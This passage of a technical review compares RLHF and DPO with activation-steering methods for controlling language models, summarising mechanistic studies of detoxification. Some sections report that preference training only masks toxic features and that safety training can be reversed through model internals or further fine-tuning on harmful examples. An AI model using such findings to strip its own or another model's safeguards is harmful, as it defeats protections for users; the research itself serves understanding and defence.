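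The launch of InstructGPT is therefore evidence that OpenAI chose behavioral training guided by human judgments, but not that the deployed models used reinforcement learning from the start. RLHF may still have influenced them indirectly. When asked which models had written the top-rated outputs, Leike answered that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", some of which may have been trained with RLHF.

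Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares text-davinci-003 with its predecessor. When sorting 250 Yelp reviews by sentiment, the new model was over 30% more accurate without examples in the prompt, but slightly less accurate with four examples (87.2% versus 91.6%). Its summaries were about 65% longer. Scale AI had supplied human feedback for the new model, so it wasn't a neutral tester, but the improvement without examples fits OpenAI's aim of having customers just state what they want.

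### How RLHF and PPLM can have the same target

The KL penalty gives RLHF a close mathematical connection to PPLM. To keep the notation short, let x now stand for a whole text. Write p(x) for its probability under the original model and π(x) for its probability under the model in training. Leaving out the extra term for GPT-3's original data, RLHF maximizes

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / p(x) )

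where both sums run over all possible texts. Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / ( p(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) )

The product p(x) exp(r(x)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives the distribution

π*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

and the quantity to maximize becomes

β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

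Training doesn't change Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the ideal result of RLHF is π*. This is the original model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β) and rescaled.

PPLM aims for p(x) p(a|x), where p(a|x) is the classifier's estimate that the text has the attribute. The two targets are identical if

r(x) = β log p(a|x)

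because exp(r(x)/β) is then p(a|x). Take a prompt with only two possible continuations:

| | Original probability | Probability of the attribute | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First continuation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Second continuation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The final probability of the first continuation is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. Perfect versions of PPLM and RLHF would both produce it about 93% of the time.

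The constant β controls how strongly the reward counts. Halving β while keeping the reward the same squares the attribute probabilities in the products. The products become 0.486 and 0.004, and the first continuation's share rises to about 99%. Without any penalty, the best strategy is to always give the highest-reward response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward, because plain reward maximization includes no incentive for variety.

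Ziegler and colleagues had already given the formula for the optimum in 2019. In their experiment with the Amazon classifier, the reward was close to the one that would match PPLM, but they used the log odds, log( p(a|x) / (1 − p(a|x)) ), instead of log p(a|x). This makes a difference when the classifier is already confident. Raising p(a|x) from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.1 to log p(a|x) but 2.4 to the log odds, so the log odds keep rewarding more cheerful text.

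Neither method reaches its target in practice. PPLM takes only a few gradient steps per token, and Ziegler and colleagues found a considerable gap between their trained model and the optimum after 2 million continuations, although longer training mostly closed it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula describes the result of RLHF trained to full convergence, which a finished product may not have reached.

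### Why the same target can give different results

Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning and decoding-time methods, including PPLM, as different ways of approximating the same kind of target. They say a method can fail because its target doesn't capture what people want or because it approximates a good target badly. RLHF had practical advantages both in choosing a target and in approximating it.

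PPLM approximates the target by looking one token ahead, while RLHF scores the whole answer. Suppose a customer asks for an answer of at most two paragraphs. While the model is writing the first paragraph, hardly any next token breaks the rule, so PPLM's classifier provides little guidance. A reward model can give a finished four-paragraph answer a low score, and PPO then makes the earlier choices that led to it less likely. Labelers found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints of this kind more often than GPT-3, though it still had trouble when a prompt contained several at once. RLHF doesn't have this advantage over every decoding-time method, because FUDGE's classifier also predicts properties of the finished text.

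RLHF also does its searching during training, so the trained model runs at its normal speed. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write 2 million continuations of 24 tokens during training, and the result was stored in the weights. PPLM is slow because it starts a new search for every token. A search during training can also carry over to new kinds of requests. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, but Ouyang and colleagues show the model writing a story in French and explaining a piece of code. They did not measure how often this worked, and the model sometimes answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

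The choice of target probably mattered even more. A PPLM classifier needs examples labeled for a defined attribute, such as toxicity, whereas a reward model can be trained on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. People can make these judgments about a poem, a recipe or a summary without explaining their reasons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expect human feedback to be most useful for judgments that people make intuitively but would struggle to write as rules for a computer.

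This advantage comes from the reward, which other methods can also use. For example, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected some of their data by having an early reward model choose among several responses. In principle, PPLM could also follow the gradient of a reward model. But its usual classifier is a single layer that reads GPT-2's own activations, whereas InstructGPT's reward model was a separate network with 6 billion parameters. With that reward model, PPLM would have had to backpropagate through both networks several times for every token.

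### The reasons that developers gave

OpenAI argued for using human preferences because safety and alignment problems are complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics don't fully capture them. Leike told Axios that to get to what humans want, "[you] have to get humans in the system." Ouyang and colleagues also cited the low training cost, the small loss of other abilities, and signs that the model could follow kinds of instructions it had rarely seen. The loss of abilities mattered to them because customers might not adopt a technique that makes a model noticeably worse.

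Ouyang and colleagues also wanted to learn how RLHF worked in a real product, because several proposals for controlling AI systems more capable than people include RLHF. This longer-term reason would have counted in favor of RLHF even if another method had performed equally well on GPT-3.

OpenAI's researchers knew about PPLM and did not dismiss it. Ouyang and colleagues call combining RLHF with such methods "a promising future path", and OpenAI listed steering among the ideas it was exploring. But Ouyang and colleagues describe PPLM, which they mention together with GeDi, as using a smaller model to change the sampling procedure. GeDi does this, but PPLM changes the model's activations. They apparently thought of steering as another way to control the output rather than a separate approach based on the model's internals.

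Solaiman and Dennison come closest to stating a preference for fine-tuning over decoding-time control. They cite Gehman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on non-toxic text reduced toxicity more than filters or control tokens did. They do not mention that PPLM scored better than fine-tuning in the same test, though the conditions probably favored PPLM.

Researchers at Anthropic started with a simpler method than RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called human feedback "complex and potentially costly" and wanted to reserve it for goals that simpler techniques could not reach. They placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's text. This reduced toxicity with little or no harm to the abilities of large models. But they expected prompting to have limits, because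 a model might only imitate an honest assistant, for instance by falsely implying that it can book a flight. In their tests, models that learned from ranked answers did much better than models that only imitated good ones.

Four months later, Bai and colleagues reported that models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on most of the benchmarks they tried after RLHF, while small models did worse. They wanted "simple and universal techniques" and warned that fixing failures case by case would treat only the visible symptoms. This warning could apply to using a separate classifier or steering vector for every unwanted behavior, but they do not connect it to steering.

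Bai and colleagues note that Google trained its dialogue model LaMDA using human ratings with several kinds of supervised training and no reinforcement learning. At Google's sister company DeepMind, Welbl and colleagues tested PPLM in 2021 and found that filtering the training data or choosing among several outputs reduced toxicity more. They did not test RLHF, so their results give a documented reason to prefer other methods to PPLM for detoxification but don't explain why a company would choose RLHF in particular.

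OpenAI combined training with other safeguards. When it launched InstructGPT, it said it would continue to review applications before they went live, monitor for misuse and provide content filters to detect unsafe outputs. With these filters, the company had less need for a second method of reducing toxicity during generation.

### What the record leaves open

Ouyang and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with any activation-level steering method. Their baselines were GPT-3 with and without a special prompt, the model after step 1, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0. The direct comparisons between PPLM and reinforcement learning in 2019 and 2022 measured sentiment and toxicity, single attributes that a classifier can recognize. InstructGPT's results show that RLHF made GPT-3 much better at following instructions, but not how well steering would have worked.

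Other explanations for the choice are plausible, but they are inferences. PPLM would have been too slow for a busy API, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason. OpenAI also had years of experience with RLHF, which it says it helped pioneer, as well as a team of labelers and a steady supply of customer prompts. These advantages probably made RLHF the natural next step, whatever the merits of the alternatives.

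Developers may also have chosen RLHF because nobody knew which activations in a large model represented "doing what the user asked". Unfamiliarity with the idea of looking inside a model is a less likely explanation, at least at Anthropic. Nelson Elhage and Neel Nanda, two of the researchers who had begun to reverse-engineer small transformers in 2021, also co-wrote the RLHF paper. In that paper, Bai and colleagues worry that their training might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that could reappear in subtler situations.

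## Did fine-tuning remove the toxic features inside the model?

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, fine-tuned the 24-layer GPT-2 against toxicity and compared its internals before and after to see whether harmful features remained. Training cut the model's toxicity score by more than half but left the value vectors that promote insults and obscenities almost unchanged. Later studies confirmed that the weights barely move, and found that the neurons with the most toxic value vectors explain only a small part of the drop in toxicity.

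### Finding toxic vectors with a probe

Geva and colleagues had searched for value vectors that promote polite words and amplified them. Lee and colleagues looked for those that promote toxic words, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Their probe works much like PPLM's discriminator, with a single vector t of 1,024 weights. They trained it on about 560,000 online comments labeled for toxicity, and it correctly classified 94% of the held-out comments.

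The vector t gives a direction in which toxic and harmless texts differ. To find value vectors that point the same way, Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity

cos(vᵢ, t) = (vᵢ · t) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖t‖)

which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. They kept the 128 most similar value vectors. One of them promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", another promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and several promote obscenities.

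They then subtracted such vectors from GPT-2's last-layer activations while it continued 1,199 prompts that usually lead to very toxic text:

x ← x − α u

Here u is the probe vector, a single toxic value vector, or the strongest direction that the 128 vectors share. They chose the strength α so that perplexity roughly matched that of the fine-tuned model.

| Change to GPT-2 | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
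|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtracting one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtracting the strongest shared direction | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| Subtracting the probe vector | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting the probe vector achieved 85% of the reduction in toxicity that fine-tuning did. But it probably works much like a soft word filter, because a fixed change this late in the network mostly lowers the scores of the same words throughout the text. For example, GPT-2 normally continued "Holy" with an obscenity, but with one value vector subtracted, it wrote "Cow". The experiment confirms that these vectors promote toxic words, but we learn less from it about what leads the model to produce toxic text.

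### What changed during training

The fine-tuning method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model. Unlike RLHF, DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation in each pair, and PPLM generated the rejected one, using the probe as a classifier to steer the text toward toxicity. Training brought no further improvement after about 6,700 pairs.

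When they compared the weights before and after, the cosine similarity was above 0.99 throughout the network, and the toxic value vectors still promoted the same words. However, the corresponding neurons were less active on the toxic prompts. A neuron's activity is f(x · k), and its key k had hardly changed either, so the difference had to come from x. Write δ for the change in x. The new activity is

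f( (x + δ) · k ) = f( x · k + δ · k )

If x · k is 2 and δ · k is −3, the neuron's activity falls from about 1.95 to −0.16, and it no longer promotes insults. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors, δ pointed in a similar direction for different prompts, so training had in effect built a steering vector into the weights. Lee and colleagues call δ an offset.

The paper traces the offset to tiny changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive on any given text, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activity rather than zero. If training moves a value vector by −0.01 along the direction of the offset and the neuron's activity is −0.1, the neuron adds 0.001 in that direction. More than 77,000 neurons come before the feed-forward step of layer 19, so these contributions can add up to a large shift even though each weight barely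 changes.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect an offset. If a and b are two possible next tokens with embeddings e_a and e_b, the final softmax gives

log p(a) − log p(b) = x · (e_a − e_b)

The quickest way to favor a over b is therefore to move x in the direction e_a − e_b, regardless of the text. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) uses this to argue that one step of preference training is equivalent to adding steering vectors. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates the effect of DPO as adding one fixed direction. Both results assume small steps or a fixed pair of tokens, whereas real training takes many steps on many different words.

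Lee and colleagues suspect that the weights moved so little because DPO discourages departures from the original model, but their very low learning rate and early stopping are another possible cause. Their training data may also have made the result unusually clean. They used the same probe to guide PPLM toward toxic text and to identify the toxic vectors, so the rejected examples already differed from the preferred ones along that direction. Ordinary human comparisons would not separate the examples so neatly.

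If training only bypassed the toxic vectors, someone with access to the model's internals should be able to bring the old behavior back. Lee and colleagues did this in GPT-2 with a small change that returned the model to about its original toxicity without changing its perplexity. When they repeated the study on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, they could restore the old behavior only partly. The toxic vectors survived there too, but training bypassed them differently. Llama 2 computes each neuron's activity as the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and training lowered both for the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues did not find the shift in earlier value vectors that they had seen in GPT-2.

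### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

If DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of toxic neurons, then making the same change in the original model should make it about as harmless as the fine-tuned one. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, who had led the earlier study, tested this on GPT-2 and three newer models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each original model, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to the average level those neurons had after DPO.

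In GPT-2, the toxicity score fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210, so the 256 neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect. Their share was 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. These scores come from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, and are not comparable with Perspective's. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the study, had put the share at 31.8%.

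The rest of the effect came from small shifts in all the other neurons. A neuron's contribution along the toxic direction t is

mᵢ (vᵢ · t)

A neuron's contribution to toxicity falls if the neuron promotes toxicity and becomes less active, or if its value vector points away from toxicity and it becomes even slightly more active. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons had shifted toward less toxic text and the rest toward more toxic text, so the improvement was the difference between two large, opposing totals. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the helpful shifts, GPT-2 and Mistral became less toxic than with DPO, and the other two models came close to DPO's results. This was partly inevitable, because they left out every shift that increased toxicity.

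In a better test of their explanation, Yang and colleagues did not use the fine-tuned model. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction or its opposite and changed each one's activity by 1%, down or up depending on whether its value vector points toward or away from toxicity. To check for damage, they had the models continue Wikipedia sentences and measured the overlap with the real continuations.

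| Model | Toxicity, unmodified | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, edited activations | Overlap, DPO | Overlap, edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

An activation-level method matched or beat fine-tuning on toxicity in all four models, but lost some overlap. The comparison slightly favors editing, because Yang and colleagues tried several settings and highlighted the one with the best balance. Still, the result is much stronger for steering than PPLM's result in the comparison with DAPT.

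The study changes Lee and colleagues' explanation but supports their main claim. In all four models, the value vectors after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those before training. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves harmful abilities "merely thinly masked".

### Silencing vectors and removing a subspace

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, also tried suppressing toxic value vectors in GPT-2. Toxicity fell by less than 0.08, and suppressing more vectors did not lower it further and sometimes made it rise again. They attribute this to the remaining neurons, which can still add up to the same direction. For example, a thousand neurons that each contribute 0.01 have the same effect as one that contributes 10. Suau and colleagues had the same problem when they set expert units to zero.

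This also explains why Lee and colleagues got a much larger reduction by subtracting a single vector. Silencing a neuron removes only what that neuron adds, while subtracting its vector from x pushes the model away from that direction regardless of which neurons contributed to it.

One can go further and remove the direction from the weights. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, introduced a method called ProFS that does this in four steps:

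1. Run the model on pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, and record the difference between their activations at each layer.
2. Take out the component that reflects common words and punctuation.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences. Together they span what the researchers call a toxic subspace.
4. Delete these directions from every value vector in the later layers.

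For a direction d of length 1, the last step is

vᵢ ← vᵢ − (vᵢ · d) d

A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so once none of them has a component along d, the output has none either. This has the same effect as removing d from the layer's output during every forward pass, but takes no extra computation. ProFS changes the weights, but it does so based on the model's internals, so it falls somewhere between steering and behavioral training. Without the second step, GPT-2's perplexity rose to 95 and its text turned into nonsense.

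Wrong labels barely affect ProFS, even if half the pairs have their labels swapped. Swapping the two sentences in a pair only reverses the sign of their difference, which still lies along the same line. DPO would train the model to prefer the toxic sentence in each swapped pair.

Duan and colleagues found that many of the layer-by-layer directions were poor. In the first and last layers of GPT-2, the directions corresponded to ordinary words or punctuation. Only the middle layers yielded clearly toxic ones. But the best directions from different layers were nearly identical. Their method, GloSS, therefore ranks the directions from all layers by how many offensive words they promote, merges the best into one "global toxic subspace", and deletes it from the value vectors. In GPT-2, this subspace has only 4 of 1,024 dimensions. Deleting random directions instead had little effect.

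| Model | Unmodified | DPO | ProFS | GloSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.480 | 0.363 | 0.268 | 0.208 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.437 | 0.374 | 0.283 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.465 | 0.453 | 0.435 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.425 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 0.271 |

Removing the wider subspace from GPT-2 reduced toxicity by 57%, far more than suppressing individual vectors. Perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.3, compared with 29.9 for DPO.

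The lead over DPO is less impressive than it looks, because this DPO model was trained on only 2,000 pairs and reduced toxicity by 24%. With more data, DPO reduced GPT-2's toxicity by 54% in Lee and colleagues' study and by 61% in Yang and colleagues', about as much as GloSS. The advantage of GloSS and ProFS is that they need far fewer pairs. Both used 500 here, and Uppaal and colleagues report large reductions with as few as 50.

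### Larger models and other training methods

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful requests rather than toxic language, and what allows a model to answer them once its refusals fail. The models had up to 32 billion parameters. Deleting at most one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers and left most other abilities largely intact. Weights identified with one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

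This complicates the claim that training only bypasses harmful features. In models without safety training, deleting such weights did more damage to other abilities. Orgad and colleagues followed OLMo 3 7B, an open model, through its stages of training and found that, from the DPO stage on, harmful answers could be separated from other abilities in this way, beyond the effect of the refusals themselves. Preference training apparently reorganizes how a model produces harmful text, even if it doesn't remove the ability. The underlying knowledge also survived the deletion, since further training on harmful examples largely brought the answers back. They describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense", partly because the altered models also refused some harmless requests.

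Other training methods may not affect a model in the same way as DPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, then tested how well a probe could tell preferred from rejected responses. DPO made the responses harder to tell apart in two of the three models, while PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, left the difficulty about the same and two other methods reduced it. The study doesn't show whether PPO would have changed the toxic value vectors, because the researchers trained only small additions to the attention matrices and left the feed-forward weights unchanged.

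### Does this favor steering?

The studies are a good argument for looking inside models. Judged only by its outputs, Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 was a less toxic model with slightly higher perplexity. Other researchers had already shown, without examining models' internals, that safety training is easy to undo, but only an analysis of the weights and activations suggested why.

Steering would not necessarily have been safer, because the toxic value vectors remain in a steered model too, and anyone who controls the model can switch the steering off. ProFS and GloSS do delete something from the model, but GPT-2 still produced toxic text afterwards, and a lower toxicity score doesn't prove that the change is harder to reverse. Keeping toxic text out of the training data may not work either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), filtering may work better against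 complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

Removing the toxic features completely may not be desirable, because a model that moderates comments has to recognize insults. Orgad and colleagues found that their altered models could still detect harmful requests and explain the danger, so it may be possible to make a model produce less harmful text without losing its ability to understand such text.

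There is little evidence on product quality. Most of these experiments measured toxicity and a rough indicator of fluency, which are weak evidence of whether a model answers customers' questions well. Uppaal and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they tested general helpfulness and harmlessness. They applied ProFS and DPO to Mistral 7B with 500 examples each, and an AI judge preferred the new responses to the original model's in 78.2% of cases for ProFS and 74.1% for DPO. OpenAI had used tens of thousands of prompts to train InstructGPT, so the test is weak evidence of which method would do better at that scale.

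It is also uncertain how much of the GPT-2 account applies to current systems, which are far larger and go through many more stages of training. Toxic neurons explained about a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is still a small model by current standards.

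## Have later steering methods done better against prompting and fine-tuning?

The early steering methods may have done worse than behavioral training only because they were immature. Research since 2023 partly supports this explanation. Steering now takes almost no extra computation, and the best recent methods match or beat common forms of fine-tuning on a benchmark of small models. But prompting has also become much more effective. Strong steering still makes text repetitive, and steering still sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect.

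### Subtracting one prompt from another

*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to compute a steering vector without a classifier, gradients or labeled examples:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer, h₊ for the first prompt and h₋ for the second.
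3. Subtract one from the other. Whatever the two prompts have in common should largely cancel out.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt and add a multiple of the difference at the same layer, starting at the first token:

x ← x + c (h₊ − h₋)

The remaining layers then run as usual. The number c sets the steering strength and is typically between 3 and 15. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With the love vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

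Adding the vector appears to do more than insert the word "Love" into the prompt. Turner and colleagues tested this with a vector for anger, made from "Anger" and "Calm", which they added at layer 20 of the largest GPT-2. When they added only the difference between the two words' embeddings at that layer, the text became at most slightly angrier, so most of the effect came from what the earlier layers had computed from the words. They judged this from samples rather than measuring it.

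Activation addition avoids PPLM's gradient steps and the separate search Subramani and colleagues run for each sentence. Computing the vector takes two forward passes, and the same vector then works with any prompt. Turner and colleagues timed the method on models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. As the models grew, the extra time as a share of a forward pass stayed about the same or fell.

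Steering worked much better for some topics than others. At the best layer of the largest GPT-2, a wedding vector produced text about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering. When Turner and colleagues tried other topics, with 1,000 texts for each, the share of relevant texts rose by only 5 to 25 percentage points.

### How the detoxification claim changed

In the October 2024 version of the paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that activation addition had achieved the best results so far on detoxification. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 (16%) for Meta's OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 (5%) for Llama 3. The researchers did not compare it with fine-tuning.

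They withdrew the claim in a later version, retitled *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, because stronger methods had appeared and a second test had gone badly. That test used posts from /pol/, a board on the website 4chan. The model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Toxicity, *RealToxicityPrompts* | Perplexity | Toxicity, /pol/ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
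| No steering | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| FUDGE | 0.103 | 16.2 | 0.269 | 20.5 |
| Language model arithmetic with a classifier | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |

Language model arithmetic combines the predictions of several models. FUDGE, a 2021 method that changes only the output probabilities, matched activation addition on the first set of prompts and beat it on the second, with hardly any loss of fluency. Activation addition is newer and was much faster than PPLM, but it did not beat the older alternatives.

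Activation addition did better than prompting when Turner and colleagues tested whether a model would continue positive film reviews in a negative tone. The model did so 20.7% of the time without steering, 26.5% with a prompt and 39.5% with activation addition. However, activation addition raised perplexity from 17.2 to 29.2, while prompting barely changed it.

Other researchers have since reduced toxicity much further. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports reductions of up to eightfold on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with little loss of other abilities, using a correction rule borrowed from control engineering. The method beat activation addition and several other activation-level methods, but those results don't show how it would compare with fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues, however, had already matched fine-tuning with DPO on toxicity by editing activations, so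 weak detoxification was a limitation of particular methods rather than of steering in general.

### AxBench

Toxicity is only one attribute, and most steering studies had compared a handful of methods on narrow tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, ranged over text, code and mathematics.

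For each concept, Wu and colleagues used an AI model to write 72 responses that contain it, and added 72 ordinary responses without it. The methods learned from these examples. Each then had to work the concept into answers to ten unrelated instructions. An AI judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (a), for addressing the instruction (b) and for fluency (c). The steering score is the harmonic mean

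3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

and is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the instruction scores nothing. For the activation-level methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on the other five.

In a separate test, the methods had to detect whether a text contains the concept. The detection score is the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The steering scores below are averages over the two layers tested in each model:

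| Method | What it changes | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | Activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts per layer) | Weights | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | Activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
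| Linear probe | Activations | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices. Difference in means, the method most similar to activation addition, subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from those for texts with it. Its steering score was a third of prompting's on the smaller model and less than a quarter on the larger one.

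Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning. However, they count LoReFT as fine-tuning because it learns from example responses in the same way, even though it learns a small edit to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. If LoReFT counts as steering, then a steering method beat LoRA on both models and tied with prompting on the smaller one. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also trains its vector on example responses and did far better than the difference in means. Training on example responses isn't enough to ensure a good score, though, since another vector trained on the same responses scored only 0.03.

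The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. This is relevant to PPLM because the gradient of a linear classifier points along its weight vector, which makes adding the probe vector similar to a simplified PPLM step. A direction that separates two kinds of text well evidently doesn't always make a model write them. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.91.

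Prompting was the only method that improved greatly with the larger model. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That's true, but customers benefit from that training whenever they use such a model. GPT-2 had no such training, so prompting was a weaker alternative to PPLM in 2019 than it is to steering methods now. Behavioral training made prompts work so well that it removed much of the need for another way to control a model.

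### The case for sparse autoencoders

In AxBench, steering with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activations into many components, worked worse than the much simpler difference in means. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the features' labels were part of the problem, because an automated system wrote them and they often described single words rather than broader ideas.

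Arad and colleagues attributed sparse autoencoders' poor steering results to the choice of features. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoders' steering scores on Gemma 2 9B. At layer 31, the autoencoders scored highest among the activation-level methods compared, and at layer 20 they reached 91% of the best method's score.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and steered Gemma 2 9B by fixing the chosen feature at a high value.

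For several forums, steering scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. But the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the new ones. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. That doesn't explain the whole improvement, because steering almost matched prompting at including the concept, which it had not done with the automatic labels. Its overall score was still lower than prompting's.

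The result is only a partial rebuttal, although the paper's title says sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend sparse autoencoders mainly for research. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product.

### Methods that catch up with prompting

The best results on AxBench came from imitating prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as something that shifts the model's activations, and trains a steering method to reproduce those shifts. In tests at layer 20 of both Gemma models, the method scored higher than prompting and several variants of LoRA because its answers expressed the concept more strongly. On the 2B model, though, they were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

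*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that a trained shift of the activations steers almost as well as LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts. The comparison used only Gemma 2 2B, but it was fairly careful, because the training settings for each concept were chosen using the other 499.

The ranking also depends on the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds a single vector at one layer, as activation addition does, but computes it differently. Across three models, it beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, while prompting remained better on AxBench. Prompts may do well on AxBench because it is easy to ask a model for a topic. The new method scored 75% to 151% higher on AxBench than the ordinary difference in means, so the simple vectors of 2023 could be improved.

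### Why the same vector helps one text and harms another

Most reliability studies examine contrastive activation addition, a successor to activation addition that averages over many pairs of examples instead of using one pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, 2024) reported that the method changed the model's behavior even after fine-tuning and on top of system prompts, with little loss of ability.

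Tan and colleagues then tested it on Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The effect varied widely between inputs, and for a significant share of them the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. This was partly because the models preferred certain answers, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question. Behaviors that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, so a better model would not necessarily solve the problem.

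In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation. They collected activation differences with seven types of prompts. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, but each often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual texts. Steering was more effective when the differences from each example pair pointed in similar directions.

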